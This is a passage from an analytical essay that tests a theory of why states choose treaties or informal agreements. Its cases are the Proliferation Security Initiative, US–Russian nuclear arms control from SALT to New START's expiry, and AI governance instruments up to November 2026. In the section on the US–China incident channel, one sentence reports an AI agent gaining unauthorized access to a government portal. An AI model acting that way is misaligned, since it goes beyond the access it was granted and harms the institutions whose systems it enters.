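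Verdier also misclassifies one of his post-Cold War examples. He describes American help to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons as informal, but in Russia it was provided under a binding agreement of June 1992.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Verdier's best example of informality after 1989 is the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which states help each other stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. The initiative was partly a response to a failed seizure. In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the *So San* on its way from North Korea to Yemen. Inspectors found 15 Scud-type missiles, but the United States and Spain had no legal basis for keeping them and let the ship go.

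President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, and eleven countries agreed on its Statement of Interdiction Principles that September. A state takes part by endorsing this non-binding text. By 2019, 107 states had done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, but China had not.

The Proliferation Security Initiative gives nobody new legal powers. Participants share intelligence, practise joint operations and look for a law that one of them can already use against a suspicious shipment, such as the customs law of a port on the ship's route. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) compares this to the police stopping a car for a broken tail-light. The initiative does not cover government-owned ships or aircraft.

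The founders of the Proliferation Security Initiative chose not to give it a secretariat. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (2021) found that they disliked the long-term expense and bureaucracy of formal organizations and wanted to concentrate on operations. In the early talks, they sidelined diplomats from countries that had no forces or agencies to contribute. Experts from 21 countries plan the joint work, participants volunteer to host meetings, and Germany runs a password-protected website. No participant can veto an activity that others want to organize. Verdier adds that a new forum let the Bush administration avoid the disputes that had deadlocked existing institutions.

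Searching for a cooperative port resembles using an outside option. In October 2003 a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. The United States reportedly asked the shipping company to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials searched it. If one government on a route refuses to help, another may agree, so the United States does not depend on a binding promise from any of them.

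To board a foreign ship on the high seas, the United States usually needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies, and no other government can give that consent. It signed binding agreements on boarding with 11 countries, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the three largest shipping registries. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements typically give the flag country two hours to refuse a boarding. The United States thus relied on informal cooperation where it had substitute partners and on treaties where it had none, as Verdier's theory predicts. However, a simpler explanation is that international law normally prohibits boarding a foreign ship without permission, so the navy needs an agreement with legal force whatever its alternatives.

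Verdier says that the Proliferation Security Initiative sidelined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would make it an informal agreement that replaced a treaty. John Bolton, the American official in charge of the initiative, told Arms Control Today in 2003 that it would add to existing treaties and export-control groups, not replace them. In 2005 governments also adopted a binding protocol on crimes at sea, with rules for boarding ships that resemble those in the American agreements.

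Nobody can say with confidence how well the initiative works. In 2006 an American official credited it with helping to stop more than 30 shipments, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that governments might have stopped them anyway. Even the interception of the *BBC China* may have been part of a separate operation. Many states endorsed the informal text, but we don't know how much it changed what they did or whether they complied for fear of losing partners.

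### What can four periods show?

Verdier has only four periods, two polarized and two not, so even a perfect match between polarization and legal form would be weak evidence. There are six ways to label two periods "formal" and two "informal", so random labels would match his prediction one time in six. The match he reports is also less than perfect, since it depends on which agreements he takes as typical of each period. He presents the history as an illustration of his theory, and it can do little more than illustrate it.

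Changes in what states negotiate about can produce the same pattern. Verdier writes that after the Cold War, attention moved from alliances and arms control, which suit treaties, to export controls and terrorism, which seem to suit informal agreements. The invented numbers below show how large this effect could be.

| | Alliances and arms control | Export controls and terrorism | Treaties as a share of all agreements |
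|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold War** | 80 agreements, 90% treaties | 20 agreements, 10% treaties | 74% |
| **After 1989** | 20 agreements, 90% treaties | 80 agreements, 10% treaties | 26% |

The overall share of treaties falls from 74 to 26 percent, even though governments choose treaties exactly as often as before on each subject. If new threats and new outside options arrived together, as Verdier might answer, a researcher would have to compare agreements on the same subject to find out whether the options made any difference.

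Cheaper communication is another possible cause. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* attributes much of the growth in informal organizations since 1990 to cheap travel, telephone calls and email, which let officials in different capitals work together without a headquarters. In 1866, by contrast, a single telegram from the US secretary of state to France cost three times his annual salary. Cheaper communication cannot explain the Concert of Europe, whose members relied on couriers, but it can explain the period since 1989 at least as well as outside options can.

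American dominance is a third possible explanation. The United States was much stronger than any other country in the 1990s, though Verdier calls the world after 1989 multipolar. Under Stone's theory, such unequal power would by itself lead to more informality.

### Testing the theory one agreement at a time

A better test would study individual negotiations instead of whole periods. Lippert (2025) shows how to do this in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*. He examined 19 agreements or groups of agreements since 1918 that limited conventional forces in Europe, scored each on nine features of delegation and judged how successful it was. Eight of the nine cases that involved countries outside the dispute received the highest score for success, compared with one of the other ten. Total delegation had only a weak relationship with success, so a single measure of formality would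 have missed the stronger link with outside participation.

Verdier's average delegation score was 1.25 out of 9 for the ten agreements from 1919 to 1940, and 5.25 for the six from 1990 to 2015. He regards delegation as one part of formality, and his theory predicts less formality after the Cold War. The higher average may not count against the theory, because five of the six later agreements dealt with local conflicts, in places such as the Balkans, Georgia and Ukraine, where the great powers' alternatives may have mattered little.

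To test Verdier's theory, a researcher would need to record what alternatives each government's officials thought they had before the talks, how serious a threat the government faced and whether it wanted a treaty. The sample should include failed negotiations. The researcher should also compare agreements on the same subject, if possible between the same two states, from before and after their alternatives changed for reasons unrelated to the agreements.

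The Soviet collapse was such a change for countries that had relied on Moscow or played the superpowers off against each other. India, Syria and Cuba lost an alternative in 1991, just as polarization fell. If outside options matter, these countries should have found informal agreements harder to sustain, but if polarization matters instead, they should have used them more, like everyone else.

The renewed rivalry among the great powers provides another test of Verdier's theory, because most of it came after he published the theory in 2015. The theory predicts a return to treaties, whereas easy communication should keep informal cooperation common. The record so far is mixed. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, and Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024. But in August 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea promised to consult each other about threats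 in a text that expressly created no legal obligations. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. The growing threat made them want a stronger alliance but fewer legal limits on their own weapons, and a single measure of polarization cannot account for that difference.

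## What does nuclear arms control show about the choice of form?

The United States has negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia, for more than fifty years. The two governments have used treaties, promises without legal force and parallel announcements. Because the partners and the subject stay the same, these agreements can be compared more closely than whole periods of history can. Neither state could negotiate with a different partner instead, so Verdier's theory implies that they needed a treaty unless both were harmony types. Without an agreement, each state could only build or cut weapons alone, and the value of doing so changed over time.

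The table lists their main agreements, with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a contrasting case.

| Agreement | Legal form | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | Satellites and other intelligence | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Treaty under international law | Satellites and other intelligence | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept its limits |
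| SALT II, 1979 | Signed treaty that the US Senate never approved | Satellites and other intelligence | Both sides broadly kept its limits until 1986 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Parallel announcements | None | Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons; Russia's compliance is in dispute |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Treaty | None of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in 2026 |
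| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No legal force for the United States | International inspections | The United States left in 2018 |

### Why states rarely limit their weapons

Two rivals could save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch a cheat without giving the inspecting state a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

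In their model, state B can try to arm in secret while state A watches it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace without arming is worth 10 in total to the two states. Without a deal they have an arms race, which leaves A with 6 and B with 2. A deal therefore saves 10 − 6 − 2 = 2, and A can offer B up to that amount as a reward for complying. Each secret attempt to arm costs B 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and success leaves B with 7. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 today. B's temptation to try is

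0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 2) − 0.1 = 0.8.

B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A detects it. If A detects a failed attempt with probability t, B's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8t) × 2 = 0.36 + 1.44t.

B complies if this is at least 0.8, so t must be at least 31 percent. If A's satellites and spies detect that share of attempts, the states need no inspections. If they detect only 10 percent, inspections must add at least 21 percentage points. Every ten points that inspections add may also shift part of the arms-race payoff from B to A, because A learns B's weaknesses.

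| Shift from B to A per ten points | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 92% | 29% | No |

Above the level in the third column, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping any deal B would accept.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in three settings. The first is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The United States was trying to organize Saddam Hussein's overthrow, and the Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam himself. Full inspections could have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his resistance to inspections as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

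Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were.

In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellite detection. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded it could not accept them at its own sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could identify any banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

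There is strong evidence that officials worried about this trade-off, though it is less clear how many arms races the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of global arming over two centuries, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that arming. Their theory predicts whether states will reach a deal, which weapons the deal will limit and how they will monitor it, but not what legal form it will take.

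### SALT with and without legal force

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' strategic missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that their own country could accept Soviet inspectors. Eight years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits without inspections. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Each side could use them to count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

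Satellites are only part of the explanation. American spy satellites had been returning film since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal, so by 1972 the technology was better but not new. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. By 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, and each side had reason to expect the other to match whatever it built.

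President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date, and Nixon submitted it to the Senate. The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for only five years because the negotiators had not settled lasting limits. Nixon sent it to both houses of Congress as an executive agreement (Kartchner and Pitman 2002, *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*). Both texts were binding under international law, which fits Verdier's theory.

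The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before its successor was ready. Each government announced that it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. The binding limits thus became informal, but their content, the parties and the satellite monitoring stayed the same.

President Carter and Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. The Senate's debate centred on whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating. The revolution in Iran had just deprived American intelligence of listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Carter asked the Senate to shelve the treaty in January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had called the treaty fatally flawed but kept to its limits as long as Moscow did the same. In 1985 he retired a missile submarine to stay within them, though he also accused the Soviet Union of violations.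 He renounced the limits in May 1986, and the United States exceeded one of them that November.

Signing a treaty creates at most a duty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, so SALT II had some legal effect at first. But by the time Reagan renounced it, the two sides had restrained their offensive forces for almost nine years without a ratified agreement on them. Verdier's mechanism cannot explain this restraint, because the period was polarized and neither rival had another partner to turn to. A simpler explanation is that each side could see the other's launchers and could build more of its own in response. For the same reason, a state with only one possible partner in the earlier missile example did better by cooperating than by cheating.

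These informal limits nonetheless depended on treaties. The two sides took their definitions from the SALT texts, and a joint commission set up in 1972 continued to discuss compliance. The episode shows that informal limits can outlast a treaty, but it does not show that the superpowers could have agreed on those limits without first negotiating a treaty.

### Cuts by announcement

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range land-based nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992.

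Speed is one explanation for the lack of a treaty. The two sides had signed START, a treaty on long-range weapons, in July 1991 after nine years of talks, and Bush wanted Soviet warheads secured before the country broke up. The United States also gave up little, because its army had less use for short-range weapons once Soviet forces were leaving Central Europe. In Verdier's terms, it was close to a harmony type and might have made many of the cuts alone. Verification may also have been an obstacle, because tactical warheads are small and often sit on military bases, and the inspections a treaty needed might have exposed too much.

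Nobody inspected the cuts, and the two governments now disagree about them. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said in February 2026 that Russia had disregarded its commitments and expanded its shorter-range forces (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He overstated the case, because Moscow did bring its tactical warheads back from the other former Soviet republics by mid-1992. But outsiders cannot establish how many of those warheads it then destroyed.

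A treaty might not have prevented the dispute, since the United States also accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty and withdrew from it in 2019. In 1993, Congress made informal cuts harder to repeat. According to Kartchner and Pitman, it amended the law so that a president could reduce American forces "in a militarily significant manner" only through a treaty or new legislation.

### The Moscow Treaty

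In 2001 the United States and Russia disagreed about whether to put nuclear cuts in a treaty. President George W. Bush planned to cut American deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 and did not think he needed a treaty to do it. President Vladimir Putin wanted a binding agreement.

Kartchner and Pitman, writing shortly before the two sides settled the matter, explained why Russia might want a treaty and the United States might not. Many people in Washington expected Russia's arsenal to shrink with or without an agreement, and wanted to keep American forces flexible. Russia relied on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces, and its satellites were deteriorating, so it depended increasingly on the inspections and data that treaties provided. A treaty also symbolized Russia's equality with the United States.

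Outside options explain these preferences well. The United States could get most of what it wanted by acting alone, while Russia needed an agreement to learn about American forces and restrain them. But Russia obtained the form it wanted even though it had the worse alternative. Power-based theories of form would not predict this unless the United States cared little about which form the agreement took.

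The text suggests that it did care little. The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 was only about 500 words long. It let each side store the warheads it removed instead of destroying them, and allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. It provided for no inspections, although START inspections continued until 2009. Both sides had to reach the limit by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Russia got the formal treaty it wanted, and the United States kept nearly all its freedom of action.

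Leading senators from both parties had also insisted on a treaty, and the Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0. Joining such an undemanding treaty revealed little about how much the United States valued its alternatives.

### The end of New START

START and its inspections ended in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START the following April. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried, which satellites cannot do.

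To win Republican votes in the Senate, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the facilities that maintain American nuclear weapons. Verdier treats the political sacrifice needed for ratification as a sign that a state means to cooperate, but part of Obama's sacrifice was this spending, which improved the American alternative to cooperation.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits, and the United States later stopped sharing data too. The treaty was still binding in its last three years, but compliance was largely unverified.

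New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the research organization NTI, Trump said this sounded "like a good idea". But in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "if it expires, it expires". Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Russia never received a formal reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

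On the same day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi were close to an informal deal. Both sides would observe the treaty's limits for at least six months while they negotiated a replacement. One American official said this would have to be "a handshake". Two sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the deal.

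Neither government confirmed such a deal. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, acknowledged an understanding that talks should begin soon. But when reporters asked about the handshake, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Fortune 2026). RFE/RL's *New START* quotes Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, as saying on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement". The envoys evidently discussed a handshake, but there is no evidence that the presidents accepted it.

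Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February 2026 that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Both governments had made such a statement in 1977, but this time only Russia did, so its pledge did not amount to an informal agreement.

DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that by late September there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been in 1977, because SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, while New START also limited the warheads on them. Lewis and Stein (2026) add in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that without agreed definitions or verification, each side can decide for itself what counts. The United States had disabled four missile tubes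 on each of its submarines to comply with New START, and Lewis thinks the navy could reopen them fairly easily.

Some American experts still wanted an informal arrangement. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, thought a temporary one could be useful, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. She warned the Senate that Russia could move ahead in a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles.

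### Adding China

The Trump administration's main objection was that New START did not limit China. Its ceiling on American forces also covered those meant to deter China, which DiNanno said was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". China refused to join disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia replied that if China had to take part, Britain and France should too.

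This is close to a proper test of Verdier's theory. The states and the subject were the same as before, but China's build-up had made the freedom to act alone more valuable to the United States. Under the theory, a state in this position should replace burdensome treaties with informal agreements. The United States instead declined Putin's informal offer and called for a new treaty with more members. China's build-up seems to have reduced the value of any limit shared only with Russia, whatever its legal form. The test is imperfect because Verdier's mechanism concerns a partner who could replace the current one, and the United States wanted China in addition to Russia.

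Russia's position also changed, from insisting on a binding text in 2002 to offering an informal arrangement in 2025, which under New START's rules was the quickest way left to keep the limits. Russia still wanted a treaty. RIA Novosti (2026) reported in October that Peskov considered the lack of any legal basis for strategic stability extremely dangerous. A state can therefore offer an informal agreement when it would prefer a treaty but cannot get one in time.

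Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) says the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. It sets no date for talks and no limits on weapons. It also repeats that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which the three governments affirmed with Britain and France in January 2022.

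*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that Putin conceded the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. China's promise of a three-way dialogue is still a change, since China had long resisted formal nuclear talks. But the promise is so vague that a state could hardly break it, and a treaty with the same wording would have restrained the three governments no more. We can therefore infer little about any government's alternatives from the declaration's informality.

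### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal between Iran, six major powers and the European Union was far more precise than the Moscow Treaty, although it had no legal force for the United States. In 159 pages, it limited Iran's centrifuges, enriched uranium and reactors in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency closely monitored Iran's nuclear plants.

Secretary of State Kerry's remark that treaties could no longer pass the Senate best explains the form of the Iran nuclear deal. A May 2015 law let Congress vote to reject the deal, but Obama could veto a rejection, and 34 senators were enough to uphold his veto. 42 senators blocked the resolution from reaching a final vote. That was more than enough support for a non-binding deal, but far less than the 67 votes a treaty would have required.

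Iran knew this support was fragile. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned its leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal. Iran had some protection because it could expand enrichment again if the United States left, but it could not quickly undo the damage from renewed sanctions.

Coe and Vaynman explain the deal's inspections through the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors in civilian nuclear plants learned little of military value beyond what they were there to check. The deal did not provide easy access to military bases, which could have helped the United States choose targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites that inspectors had visited. Whether or not the inspections helped the attackers, the attacks gave other governments a reason to fear openness even at declared nuclear sites.

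President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within its limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. A treaty would not necessarily have lasted, since George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate. Both treaties did require six months' notice, whereas the United States could leave the Iran deal at once. Trump might have found the deal harder to abandon if it had won the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs, but that political support would have protected it as much as its legal status.

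### Verification, domestic politics or outside options?

Verification explains which weapons these agreements limited much better than it explains their legal form. Negotiators limited launchers in 1972 because satellites could count them, and intermediate-range missiles in 1987 once they had found inspections that both sides could tolerate. But the Moscow Treaty was binding and had no inspections of its own, while the Iran deal was non-binding and had intrusive ones. The superpowers also observed the SALT limits informally, monitoring them with the same satellites they had used under a binding agreement.

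Domestic politics is the best explanation for the form of the Iran deal, and it explains why SALT II was signed but never ratified. It also helped make the Moscow agreement a treaty, since senators wanted a vote. These pressures came mainly from the United States. Putin faces little opposition in parliament, so Russia's preference for a treaty is a weaker signal than an American president's would be.

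Outside options best explain what each side wanted in 2002, and they help explain why the United States could cut tactical weapons in 1991 without a guarantee. In both cases, the alternative to an agreement was to act alone. No government in these negotiations could deter cheating by threatening to find another partner, which is how Verdier expects informal agreements to survive. The US–Russian record gives some support to his claim that a state with good alternatives will resist a treaty, but not to his explanation of why states keep informal promises. Between 1977 and 1986, the two rivals kept theirs by watching each other and threatening to respond in kind.

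## What form have international agreements on frontier AI taken?

Nearly all international agreements on frontier AI are informal. They contain few promises that a government could clearly break, whereas nuclear arms control agreements set numerical limits that each side could check. The table rates the main instruments on obligation, precision and delegation.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
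|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | None in law | Low: names risks and promises more talks | None |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 16 AI companies at first | None in international law | Medium: each company sets its own risk limits | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened for signature September 2024 | States that ratify it, and the European Union if it does | High: a treaty | Fairly low: general principles | Low: regular meetings of the parties, but no court |
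| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None in law | Low: broad aims | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | United States and China | Apparently none | Low: no definition of an incident | None |
| Human-control understanding | November 2026 | United States and China, according to the United States | Apparently none | Low: no published text | None |
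| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | None in law | Low: no deadlines or common limits | Slight: outside testing "where appropriate" |

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council, and it binds only those that ratify.

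The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence sets general duties. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each government decides whether to apply the same rules to companies or to address the risks from private AI in some other way. Governments must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but they do not have to impose one.

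The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts most research on systems that are not yet in use. A government could therefore ratify it and still build AI weapons or let a company train a dangerous model in secret. The convention is high on obligation, but it requires little of states on the matters that most worry their rivals.

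The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but the EU's institutions passed it as legislation, so member states were not choosing between a treaty and an informal agreement. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some scholars call the Act the first binding international regulation of AI.

### Declarations and company pledges

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 warned that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep discussing it. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 has many more supporters, but it is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

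Governments may reject an agreement even when it is informal. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a non-binding statement on AI. The United States and Britain refused, but neither objected to its legal form. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

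The most demanding promises in the table came from companies. In Seoul in 2024, OpenAI, Google, China's Zhipu and 13 others promised to decide in advance what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. However, each company chooses its own level, and nobody can overrule it. Because the parties are companies, the commitments are not an informal agreement in the sense used here, and theories of why states avoid treaties do not directly apply to them.

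France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Natorski finds that companies and civil society groups take part in much of the diplomacy on AI, but that states still decide what goes on the agenda and what to accept.

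### The US–China agreement of September 2026

The agreement between the United States and China began in trade talks. Their negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from both governments had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

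President Trump publicly rejected regulation, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

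Each side had also suspected that warnings about AI were a trick to help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that Trump had called fears that AI might threaten humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of spreading fear to help the United States.

The United States and China published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account is a list of eight outcomes, which appears in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on that list.

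The American and Chinese accounts are almost identical on AI. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. They differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "in November 2026" in the Chinese list and "by November 2026" in the American text. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

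The two accounts are best read as evidence of an informal agreement. They are more than parallel announcements, because each government describes a commitment that they made together. Both accounts use the word "agree", which drafters usually keep for treaties, but governments rarely create legal duties through a press fact sheet, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement".

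In these accounts, neither government promised to notify the other of anything, as the United States had proposed they should; the channel only allows them to send messages. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If an American system broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, officials could not tell from the published wording whether they were supposed to call Beijing.

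ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. But the Chinese analyst Wang Zichen saw an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". The Chinese list also included a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### The human-control understanding

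Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope of the promise unclear, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. A rule limited to major operations might not cover a drone that picks its own targets.

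China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the meeting differently. In its report, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report mentions no promise about military decisions and presents human control as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two leaders. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

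A narrower promise from November 2024 is better documented. President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' written accounts include this. By contrast, if China broke the 2026 understanding, it could deny having made it. The declaration on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen shows that the governments could put a vague promise in a shared text when they wanted to.

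Trump's public position on regulation had not changed. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, according to *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

### Speed and ratification

If Lipson is right about the drawbacks of treaties, governments should prefer informal agreements on frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and ratification is slow. Consistent with this, the United States and China announced the incident channel within about a week of discussing it, whereas the Council of Europe needed more than two years to negotiate its convention. Lipson also expects states to use treaties where conditions change slowly, which fits the convention because it consists of general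 principles that new models are unlikely to make obsolete.

The need for ratification is a poor explanation for why the incident channel is non-binding, because similar channels have been made binding without it. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, through a binding memorandum that took effect on signature. A 1971 agreement, which also took effect on signature without a Senate vote, required them to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Trump could probably have made the incident channel binding in the same way in 2026.

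The cost of making a treaty also does not explain why governments have promised so little. Abbott and Snidal's theory and Roger's data both point to more formality where cheating is a serious danger, as it might be with the secret training of AI models. But no agreement between governments in the table limits what anyone may train, so there is little cheating for a treaty to prevent, which may be why governments avoided treaties.

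### A free hand for the leading states

Power-based theories predict that the states with the strongest AI industries will resist binding limits and get their way, because other states need their participation. Trump's statements fit this prediction well. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States can also slow China's progress by restricting chip sales, which doesn't require China's consent, so it has less need to bargain for limits.

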